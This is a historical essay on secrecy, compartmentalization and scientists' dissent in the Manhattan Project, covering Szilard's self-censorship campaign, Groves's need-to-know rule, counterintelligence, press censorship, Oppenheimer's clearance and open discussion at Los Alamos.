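# Compartmentalization, Secrecy and Scientists' Dissent in the Manhattan Project

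## The project and why it was secret

The Manhattan Project, an American program with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs. The Army's Manhattan District ran it from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves. The Army exploded a test device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. Until then the government hid the purpose of the work from the public, nearly all of Congress and most of the people who did it. Inside the project Groves enforced compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person or group learned only its own part.

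That practice predated Groves, and secrecy in atomic physics predated the Army's involvement. Refugee physicists began asking their colleagues to hold back papers more than three years before Groves took charge. They feared what Germany might do with the results, and the government later gave much the same reason for its own secrecy.

### Fission and the problem of material

At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch in Scandinavia, discovered that neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, can split uranium. Groves (1945) explained this process, called fission, in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. When a free neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom breaks in two, releases a relatively large amount of energy and frees more neutrons. These neutrons can split further atoms, which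 free still more neutrons, in what physicists call a chain reaction. Time's *Atomic Age Atomic Chain Reaction* compared this to burning particles of paper igniting their neighbors. The reaction produces an explosion only if enough material, the critical mass, comes together very fast.

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons without splitting. These two isotopes, or forms of the same element, behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate them. The project's engineers had to exploit their small difference in weight. They pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes that let the lighter isotope pass more readily. They held a uranium liquid in pipes between a hot and a cold surface, where the lighter part collected at the top. They also sent electrically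 charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, in which the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. Any of these methods could in principle do the whole job, but Groves told Stimson that the best results came from using the membranes and the hot-and-cold pipes to partly enrich uranium for the magnetic plant.

Plutonium offered a way to avoid sorting uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it turns, after a few steps, into this new element, which also splits. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because the two elements are chemically different. Making plutonium required a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, which was a large block of graphite with uranium cylinders in tubes running through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that uranium-238 did not absorb too many of them and stop the chain reaction. After about three months, workers took the cylinders out and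 chemists extracted the plutonium.

### Sites, scale and command

Most of the money went to making uranium-235 and plutonium, because both were difficult to produce. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium separation plants stood, cost $1.19 billion. Hanford, the plutonium production site on some 450,000 acres of semi-desert in Washington State, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, about four percent of the total. Its staff worked on a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, and on an "implosion" device that used high explosives to squeeze a sphere of plutonium.

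University laboratories did much of the underlying science. At Columbia, Harold Urey directed research on separating isotopes by diffusion. At Berkeley, Ernest Lawrence developed the magnetic method. Arthur Compton concentrated the reactor work at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), where Enrico Fermi's group produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) recounts the event from both men's perspectives.

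At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The historian Wellerstein's (2013) *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* gives a slightly lower figure, 125,310 in June 1944, from a once-secret Army personnel report. Peak figures leave out people who had already left or had not yet joined, and construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended, though this is rough because it assumes the same turnover rate at every site. By that estimate, the project had to hire nearly four times as many people as it employed at its peak, and its security officers had to check them and keep them quiet.

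Very few people in the project could see the whole of it. President Franklin Roosevelt limited policy decisions to a handful of men. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) names them as Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, the Harvard president James Conant, and Vannevar Bush himself, who directed the government's wartime research office. In September 1942 members of this group set up a Military Policy Committee, with Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, and a general and an admiral as the other members. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Smyth that the government published days after Hiroshima, describes Groves as the committee's executive officer. Under Groves, a district engineer, first Colonel James Marshall and later Kenneth Nichols, administered the District. The heads of the scientific work, Compton,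 Lawrence, Urey and J. Robert Oppenheimer of Los Alamos, coordinated their programs largely through meetings with Groves.

*Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) addressed him as the man in charge of "all the development and manufacturing aspects" of the program, under the committee's general direction. In practice, this made one officer responsible both for finishing the bomb and for deciding who could know about it.

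### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew which element would sustain one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. Szilard patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

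News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He went to Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia, and urged him to keep uranium work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a possibility he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions at once. Fermi also considered publication basic to scientific morality, and since he thought the danger was low, he saw no reason to set that principle aside.

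In March, the Columbia physicists found that fission releases neutrons. They finished writing up the result on the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi gave in because he thought the majority should decide, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing them.

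Under the plan, scientists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The plan now depended on Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group had already published its discovery of the neutrons released in fission in mid-March.

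Joliot refused in early April. Smyth attributed this to a single letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart found other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he feared losing credit and, with it, funding for nuclear power research. He also could not tell how serious the proposal was, because it came from refugees on the edge of the Columbia department, and Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. Meanwhile, a news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result. Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium.

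Weart judges that Szilard came very close to succeeding. But the sceptics had good reason for doubt, because German and Soviet physicists already knew about fission, and manuscripts passing around four countries would probably have reached them. The scheme could have gained some time but was unlikely to secure a lasting monopoly.

Szilard continued to seek secrecy one paper at a time. In February 1940 he withheld his own calculations for a reactor. He then asked Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that ordinary graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never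 obtained enough of. Weart writes that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the correct figure would have brought Germany closer to a reactor and still left it far from a bomb. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that in effect predicted the plutonium route to a bomb.

A general system replaced these private appeals that spring. Smyth dates the proposal to an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, where Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin called for a committee to control publication. Weart places Breit's initiative around the start of June, so the two dates may mark the proposal and the start of the work. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and his subcommittee on uranium read them and advised whether to print. Breit promised authors eventual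 publication with the original date. Participation was voluntary, and the system worked. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but France was now falling. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Inference (2021) recounts. Readers in the Soviet Union noticed the resulting gap in the journals.

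### From voluntary silence to "absolute secrecy"

Physicists had so far restricted only what they published, but government funding brought restrictions on what they could tell one another. In June 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a new weapons research body under Bush, absorbed the small federal committee on uranium. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the new committee copied the security regulations of the Army and Navy because it expected to work mainly for them. Its subcommittees had to keep information strictly compartmentalized, classify sensitive material (mark it secret and restrict who could see it) and obtain a clearance, an official finding of trustworthiness, for every employee. Compartmentalization thus came to uranium research as a standard military rule, more than two years before Groves took charge. Szilard,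 who had asked for secrecy to keep results from Germany, later complained bitterly about secrecy between American laboratories.

Bush also saw secrecy as a means of controlling people. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical, but Bush overrode the refusal. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush reasoned that physicists already knew too much for exclusion to protect anything, so it was safer to take a doubtful man in, swear him to secrecy and watch him. Bush added that if a bomb came close to being built, the government might have to do this with "practically every physicist in the country".

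Roosevelt gave only brief instructions about secrecy. In January 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he returned a scientific report to Bush with a handwritten note advising him to keep it in his own safe. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, dated 11 March, Roosevelt (1942) agreed that the War Department could take over the project if Bush was certain the department had made "all adequate provision for absolute secrecy". He did not define the phrase, and Wellerstein shows that over the following years officials read it as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy that covered even the existence of a secret project.

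Roosevelt asked for speed in the same four-sentence note, calling time "very much of the essence". He did not say whether speed or secrecy should come first if they conflicted. Groves later called speed "paramount" when he explained why he had cleared some scientists whom security officers distrusted.

### What the secrecy was meant to achieve

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, secrecy was officially meant to keep the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons and to make Germany less likely to speed up its own work or attempt espionage and sabotage. It was also meant to let the Allies use the bomb with maximum surprise.

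The United States had reason to hide even its interest in the bomb. In June 1942 Bush and Conant advised that if competent scientists thought four production methods would work, the enemy could surely succeed too, given enough time. By that reasoning, the most useful thing Germany could learn was that the Americans considered the bomb worth an enormous effort. American officials also feared that Germany was already ahead.

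That fear had gone by 23 April 1945, when Groves told Stimson that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of one. Surprising Japan and preventing espionage remained reasons for secrecy, though Groves now described the Soviet Union, an ally, as the country seeking the project's secrets through its agents.

The official list of reasons for secrecy omits a domestic one. Wellerstein argues that the project's leaders feared Congress because a budget cut or public debate could stop the bomb, whereas the Germans learning of it probably could not. Groves reported that Roosevelt had approved telling seven members of Congress only the project's general purpose, so that its funding could pass.

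| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | Physicists announce and confirm uranium fission | Smyth |
| March–April 1939 | Szilard's group tries to withhold fission papers; Joliot refuses | Weart |
| 21 October 1939 | The first federal uranium committee meets | Smyth |
| April 1940 | Breit proposes a publication committee | Smyth |
| June 1940 | The National Defense Research Committee takes over uranium work and adopts military secrecy rules | National Counterintelligence Center |
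| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to hurry the research but not to begin production | Department of Energy |
| 11 March 1942 | Roosevelt requires "absolute secrecy" | Roosevelt |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan District | Smyth |
| 17 September 1942 | Stimson puts Groves in charge of the Army's work | Smyth |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's group achieves a chain reaction in Chicago | Byers |
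| 1 May 1943 | The Army takes over the research contracts | Smyth |
| August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on sharing atomic work | Groves |
| June 1944 | Employment peaks at 125,310 | Wellerstein |
| 16 July 1945 | The Army tests the first device at Alamogordo, New Mexico | Brookings |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Brookings |
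| 12 August 1945 | The government releases Smyth's account | Atomic Archive |
| 1946 | Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a special legal category for nuclear secrets | Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* |

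## Compartmentalization as a rule

Groves wanted each person on the project to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center quotes him in its history of the project's security, along with the Manhattan District regulations that enforced the idea. A person could have classified information only if he needed it for his job, and only as much of it as was "necessary for him to execute his function". A pipefitter at a uranium plant, for instance, could learn what pressure a valve had to hold without learning what gas would pass through it.

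The District also told its managers to put employees into "small working groups or teams so far as possible", each on its own part of the job, and to forbid them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. This went further than any control on paperwork, because it also stopped employees from learning about that work by talking to colleagues.

Groves said that the policy covered the executive branch, the military and Congress, and that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". He made an exception for a few members of Congress when the project needed their help with its budget.

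A need-to-know test is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the need. A chemist can't ask for a measurement if he doesn't know that anyone has made it, so his superiors have to know enough about every group's work to see who could use what. Very few people in the project knew that much. Smyth, who ran two of its divisions, once joked to the *New Yorker* that the rules did not allow him to talk to himself (Wellerstein 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*).

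### What compartmentalization was not

The Army used several other kinds of secrecy alongside compartmentalization, and each controlled something different. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, lists staff vetting, fences and censorship.

Classification applies to documents and facts. One section of the District's security staff reviewed the project's equipment, materials, processes and administrative business and decided how secret any mention of each should be in letters and reports. It also advised on the classification of thousands of contracts. A "secret" stamp limits a report's readers to people who may handle secret papers, and need to know determines which of those people should read it.

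Clearance meant that a person was trusted, but it did not entitle a chemist at Oak Ridge to read reports from Hanford. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes FBI background checks that often took several weeks and sometimes included contacting relatives and former employers. Workers' badges obscured the difference between clearance and access. Senior scientists generally wore white badges, had the highest clearance and knew that the project was building an atomic bomb. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required.

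Los Alamos stood on a remote site behind a guarded perimeter, and a second barbed-wire fence separated the technical buildings from the houses. These barriers controlled where people could go but did not limit conversation among those inside, and the scientists there talked to one another far more freely than Groves's rule allowed elsewhere.

Censorship comes later, when someone who already has the information tries to send it out. Officials at Los Alamos censored the laboratory's mail. Cover stories, unlike the other methods, give out false information. The project's counterintelligence officers used one when they worked in the Pentagon under the dull name of the Investigation Review Branch.

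### The rule at work

Bush's research office had applied compartmentalization mainly to laboratories. The Army extended it to nearly everything the project did, including its dealings with ordinary suppliers. The District had production blueprints broken up and distributed so that each recipient learned as little as possible about the whole plant. When it ordered equipment from commercial firms, it specified that no item should be manufactured and assembled in the same place. As the plants neared operation, their managers had instructions to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, which made it harder for any one firm to guess the purpose from the quantities and mix.

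The District's security staff also gave code names to sites, materials, pieces of equipment and the better-known scientists, so that an outsider would learn little from a stray letter. Los Alamos became Site Y, plutonium became 94, the implosion bomb became Fat Man, and Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas.

Most employees knew only about the work at their own site, and most did not know exactly what their own building made. Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the project was building an atomic weapon. At peak payroll, that would be about 1,250 people. The guess fits what the District told its workers.

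At the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium isotopes with magnets, officials used a cover story to fill the gap that compartmentalization left in workers' understanding. They gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product, and warned them that they were hearing it only so that they could do their jobs. The officials evidently thought that people worked better with some idea of what they were doing, even a false one.

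The District used written agreements to control exchanges between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide what Chicago's Met Lab and Los Alamos could tell each other. They agreed to exchange only data that would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". The agreement barred certain categories of information about production reactors, military weapons and the timing of developments. It named the people at each laboratory who could take part and limited them to formal reports, secret letters, and visits or conferences. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a specially designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Anyone who needed to share something outside an agreement had to apply to the district engineer or to Groves.

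The negotiators nonetheless wrote that their main aim was "as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible". Richard Tolman, the physicist who advised Groves, worried that the terms might be too restrictive for the work. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and Teller were also troubled by how limited the channels for exchanging information were.

Compartmentalization also gave officials an excuse to withhold information they did not want to share. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the Americans had already divided the work too finely to be efficient, and were surprised to hear that Groves planned to divide it further. They soon found that the Americans were using the policy to justify telling them less. It took many months of negotiation to settle what information Britain would receive.

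### The men who enforced it

By his own account, Groves inherited a lax system. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he recalled that Conant had been worried enough to borrow an Army intelligence officer, John Lansdale, a young lawyer from Cleveland. Lansdale spent time at Berkeley under a false identity, and the scientists talked to him freely. When he revealed what he had learned, there was "great horror all the way around". Bush and Conant told Groves at the start that they hoped he would tighten security.

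Lansdale built a discreet network inside Army intelligence. He visited the Army's regional commands and asked each to pick one officer who would report to him, bypassing the officer's own intelligence chief and commanding general. His unit was in the Pentagon, but in practice he answered to Groves. In early 1943 the District formed its own intelligence section, which eventually ran eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena.

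At the end of 1943 the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands. Groves objected that a suspect could then move from New York to Baltimore without his record following him. He blamed the change on Eleanor Roosevelt because of rumours that she wanted to shield people with Communist records. The National Counterintelligence Center says instead that the department wanted to economize at home and concentrate on work overseas. Groves responded by taking Lansdale and his unit into the project.

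Groves let Lansdale choose the staff, and they picked nearly 200 men. Most of the officers were young lawyers, many of whom had not yet passed the bar. The enlisted men included former detectives, police sergeants and insurance adjusters, who were used to investigating. Groves also wanted a few men with unusual connections. One was the son of the head of New York's uniformed police, which gave him access to every police department in the country. Another, a wealthy New Yorker named Philip Fell, followed suspects through nightclubs where the headwaiters already knew him. His wife went with him but didn't know what he was doing.

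The organization had an awkward chain of command. Lansdale worked from Groves's office in Washington, while the local security officers reported through Oak Ridge to Nichols, the district engineer. Lansdale was supposed to advise the officers, but he gave them orders, sometimes to do things Nichols had forbidden, and Groves had to rein him in.

For an ordinary employee, enforcement began with a background check and a signed pledge of silence. When the routine check raised doubts or produced too little information, the District's own agents investigated further. They paid particular attention to scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, above all from countries under Axis control. Employees were then reminded of the need for secrecy by training films, payroll inserts, telephone stickers and billboards. Security staff had trouble making these reminders persuasive because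 compartmentalization kept them from explaining what the secret was or why it mattered. They had to ask workers to accept the need for secrecy on faith, out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

In 1943, when suspected espionage cases seemed to be increasing, Groves also had counterintelligence agents work undercover as employees in project offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and searched suspects' records. Permanent surveillance squads followed suspects outside, posing as hotel clerks, bell captains, tourists, electricians, painters and gamblers. They carried telephoto cameras and hidden recording devices.

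Bodyguards accompanied the most important scientists (Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi) almost continuously, and other scientists at intervals. Colonel Marshall, the first district engineer, had suggested that the guards also serve as drivers, which hid their purpose and made accidents less likely. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, travelled as his special assistant and joined the local police force when Compton was living at Oak Ridge.

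These agents protected the scientists and also watched them. Wellerstein describes a 1944 memo in which Lansdale passed on an agent's report about Niels Bohr, who was in America under the name Nicholas Baker, and his son Aage. The agent found both men extremely absent-minded, and one of the team had kept them from walking into the path of a car. Wellerstein points out that the report shows how closely the agents watched people who may not have noticed them.

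Most of the cases that reached investigators were mundane. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* draws its figures from the District's declassified history. From September 1943, agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. An employee who broke the rules usually received a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning not to do it again.

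In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons had contrasted the power of God with the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. They traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The District pursued such cases because it believed it could secure information completely only by tracing every leak to its source.

### Letters and newspapers

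Los Alamos had the strictest control of private correspondence. Officials regularly censored mail there from late 1943, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they inspected every incoming and outgoing item. They removed references to the site's location, its work and technical details. Security officers questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he liked to send his wife and asked him to stop. Censorship frustrated people there, though many veterans of the project later argued that it had been essential.

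The press was harder to control, because no government censor could stop a newspaper from printing a story. District staff checked stories only after publication, beginning with a few leading papers and gradually extending this to some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. The readers, several of whom came from the Women's Army Corps, looked for anything that might reveal classified information, draw attention to the project or help an enemy agent work out its nature.

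The alternative was the Office of Censorship, a wartime agency that asked editors and broadcasters to voluntarily avoid listed subjects. Bush proposed in February 1943 that it cover atomic energy. Groves and General George Strong, the Army's intelligence chief, hesitated for months, fearing that the results "might be more detrimental than otherwise". Anyone who read a list of forbidden words would learn what the government wanted to hide. Nathaniel Howard, a former newspaper editor who was the agency's assistant director, finally persuaded them that there was no other way to keep the press quiet.

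On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, asked the press and radio not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, or the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons, the machines physicists use to accelerate particles. He also listed chemical elements to avoid, including uranium. The request went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, according to The New York Review of Science Fiction (2017). Most editors complied, but the request fit poorly with the need-to-know principle, because it gave thousands of editors without clearances a fair outline of the subject.

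The agency also advised against total silence near the big plants. Hanford had displaced landowners and ended up in court, and readers would have noticed if the local papers ignored it. Groves therefore allowed limited local coverage that did not disclose the site's purpose or its connection with other parts of the project. District officers visited nearby editors and radio operators to ask for their cooperation. One of the men who dealt with the papers, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, promised to give them the story when it broke, and he did so on the day of the first bomb. At Los Alamos, which was isolated and run by the military, the Army tried to keep the site out of the press altogether.

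Compartmentalization didn't entirely succeed in keeping the project secret. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, published a story about a "forbidden city" after a holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, estimated the population and passed on rumours of huge explosions. He also repeated gossip that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work, because each had to hand it on to the next man. Wellerstein counts this among the details useful to a spy, since the effort to divide the work suggested that it was important.

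Security officers at Los Alamos concluded that they could not have prevented the article, which Raper had probably assembled from local talk and an entry in *Who's Who*. Groves had him investigated, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a related story. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

Breit's voluntary screening of physics papers was still nominally in effect in June 1945, but his committee had almost nothing left to review. Smyth explains that most of the country's physicists were doing war work and few were writing for the open journals.

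### Two claims for one rule

Groves later defended compartmentalization by saying that it "provided an adequate measure of security" and "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". These are separate claims, though people often repeat them as a single argument. The rule could have kept the project secure without making it more efficient, or the reverse.

Compartmentalization can limit what a spy is able to pass on, though it can't stop an employee from becoming one. To test whether it limited the damage in the Manhattan Project, a historian would want to know what information each person who passed on secrets had access to, how much of that information came from outside his own job, and what he could have learned in a project without internal barriers. The historian would also have to separate the effect of compartmentalization from the effects of fences,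 censors and luck. Wellerstein thinks luck played a large part, since so many clues were available for an enemy to put together.

The number of spies that the District caught is a poor measure of how well compartmentalization worked. Aftergood (2014) found a page of the District's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials concluded that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". They were mistaken. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's men tapped telephones and opened letters but caught no spy at Los Alamos. That counts against his investigators but not clearly against his rule, which he had partly given up at Los Alamos. The fact that a spy learned a great deal there is some evidence for Groves's view that free discussion endangered secrecy.

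The efficiency claim needs different evidence, ideally a comparison of how quickly open and divided groups solved similar problems, including the hours lost to duplicated work or to waiting for answers that another group already had. Groves offered no such comparison. He had completed large projects on schedule as an Army engineer, and Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. He therefore probably thought that physicists who took up other groups' problems would cause delays.

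The claim is most believable for the plants, where thousands of people had to steadily run a process that was already designed. An operator gained little from knowing how the neighbouring building worked. Even there, the false explanation given to workers at the electromagnetic plant suggests that managers did not think ignorance made people more productive. The claim is much weaker for research, because nobody can know in advance which fact from another group will matter. Comparing other sites with Los Alamos does not isolate the effect of open discussion, because Los Alamos also had different problems and an exceptional staff.

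### Clearing Oppenheimer

The need-to-know rule offers no protection against a person whose job requires him to know nearly everything. Groves faced that problem with Oppenheimer, who had only an interim clearance from Bush's office when Groves chose him to lead Los Alamos in February 1943. Bush, Conant and the other scientific leaders knew in general terms about Oppenheimer's past. In the 1930s he had been drawn to several Communist-front organizations and had given money to causes the party supported, though he had never been a member. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. He had begun to doubt the Communists after the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, but he kept contributing to Spanish war relief through party channels until the spring of 1942.

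Because trained scientists were scarce, the project's policy in doubtful cases was to weigh the risk against what the person could contribute. Most people with a troubling record could work in a part of the project where they would learn little, but the director of the bomb laboratory could not be isolated in this way.

The question became urgent that spring. At Groves's request, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who headed counterintelligence for the Army's West Coast command, was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley. Several suspects had, or seemed to have, ties to Oppenheimer. On 29 June Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". He gave Groves three options: replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible; train a deputy who could take over; or, with Strong, call Oppenheimer to Washington, brief him on the Espionage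 Act, and tell him that the government knew about his affiliations and would tolerate no leaks. Pash recommended the third.

Pash expected Oppenheimer, whether or not he was loyal, to cooperate with any plan that left him in charge, because he would want to protect his future, his reputation and the honour that success would bring him. Pash also proposed to assign him two specially trained counterintelligence agents as bodyguards and to tell him that they were there to protect him from Axis violence. The agents would report on him as well.

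Groves made a quick visit to Los Alamos, where he presumably talked to Oppenheimer, and on 15 July he directed that Oppenheimer's clearance go through. Back in Washington a few days later, he ordered it issued "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

Four years later Groves explained the decision to the Secretary of War. He had realized that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer, but he had studied the record himself and judged that Oppenheimer was "fundamentally a loyal American citizen" whose value to the project justified employing him. Groves therefore cleared him both to save time and because he thought the suspicion was wrong. Since he was responsible for both the bomb and its secrecy, he could act on that judgment without persuading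 anyone else.

The decision could be defended even on security grounds, with the argument Bush had used for Compton in 1942. Oppenheimer had worked on the project since late 1941 and had led the study of bomb design since the summer of 1942. Dismissing him would have left a man with all that knowledge outside the project and with a grievance. It is an uncomfortable argument, however, because it grows stronger the more someone under suspicion has already learned.

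The arrangement came under strain within weeks. In late August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend on the university's staff had been acting as a go-between for Soviet representatives, but he refused to name the friend, saying he was sure the man had stopped. He named Haakon Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to, and Groves kept Oppenheimer as director.

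## Free discussion inside Los Alamos

Groves wanted compartmentalization to apply inside Los Alamos as well, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, a short history of the laboratory's early months. Many of the scientists he needed had worked on other secret war projects, and they strongly opposed dividing up the laboratory. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961) describes the bargain that settled the matter, in which scientists could talk freely to one another inside the laboratory in return for tighter restrictions on their contact with everyone outside it. Hawkins, a University of California philosopher who helped to run the laboratory's security, finished this official account in August 1946, so he was writing about arrangements he had helped to enforce.

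The scientists had a practical case for open discussion. In 1942 at least nine universities and institutes shared the research on bomb physics under separate contracts, and by October the lack of a single organization in one place was seriously hampering even the basic nuclear measurements. To design the bomb, physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems that many of them could not foresee, and finish by the time the plants delivered enough uranium-235 or plutonium. Hawkins considered free communication "indispensable" for this.

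The site's isolation made free discussion acceptable to the Army. In November 1942 the project's leaders chose a ranch school on a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. They wanted room to test explosives, and they wanted to keep the staff from leaking secrets through friends and professional acquaintances.

### A civilian laboratory on an Army post

Groves at first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory and commission its scientists as officers. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Oppenheimer did not necessarily dislike the idea, but the scientists he was trying to recruit did. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radar laboratory, told him that a military environment would not suit research. According to Atomic Archive, scientists also feared that a chain of command was a poor way to make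 scientific decisions.

Oppenheimer asked for a written statement that he could show to recruits. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), dated 25 February 1943, divided the work into two periods. During the first, the laboratory would mainly do experimental research, and the staff would be civilians working under a University of California contract. The second would begin no earlier than 1 January 1944 and involve large-scale experiments with dangerous materials. The scientists and engineers would then be commissioned officers, though no civilian would have to accept a commission.

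Groves and Conant also divided authority over the site between Oppenheimer and an Army commanding officer, who would both report to Groves. Oppenheimer would be responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The commanding officer would look after living conditions, keep out trespassers and supply guards to enforce the precautions Oppenheimer considered necessary.

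Groves and Conant's letter did not promise free discussion, but Hawkins considered the division of authority a guarantee of it, because the Army could not control what scientists told one another if Oppenheimer ran security. The arrangement also let Groves hold Oppenheimer responsible for any leak.

Bacher came to Los Alamos and led its experimental physics, while Rabi served only as a consultant. The Army never turned the laboratory into a military one. Hawkins explains that the difficulties Groves and Conant had expected from a civilian staff did not appear. Groves had kept the right to change his mind, however, which worried the laboratory's leaders. Scientists often forgot to lock up their papers, and night patrols collected about thirty loose documents a week. Oppenheimer and his colleagues feared that such lapses would give the Army a reason to take over security.

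### Who could know what

Newcomers learned from the start what the laboratory was for. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theorist who had worked with Oppenheimer at Berkeley, lectured to the staff on how a fission bomb would work and how much material it would need. Edward Condon, the Westinghouse physicist whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, wrote up the lectures. Condon recalled in an interview that the laboratory used this text throughout the war to instruct new arrivals (Weiner, 1968, *Edward Condon*).

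On 21 June Oppenheimer issued a memorandum on sharing information, which Wellerstein describes as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rule. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking. Written reports went to the library's document room, which kept a list of who could read all or some of them. Group leaders could give someone access to a particular piece of information, and division leaders could give general access to anyone with a clearance by writing a recommendation.

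According to Hawkins, the laboratory's policy was to share information with anyone who "could work more effectively" with it. This test was much looser than the Manhattan District's because the information only had to help someone do his job, even if he could do it without. Scientists who knew the work, rather than a security officer, made the decision. By January 1945 the document room held 6,090 reports, and about a tenth of them circulated each week.

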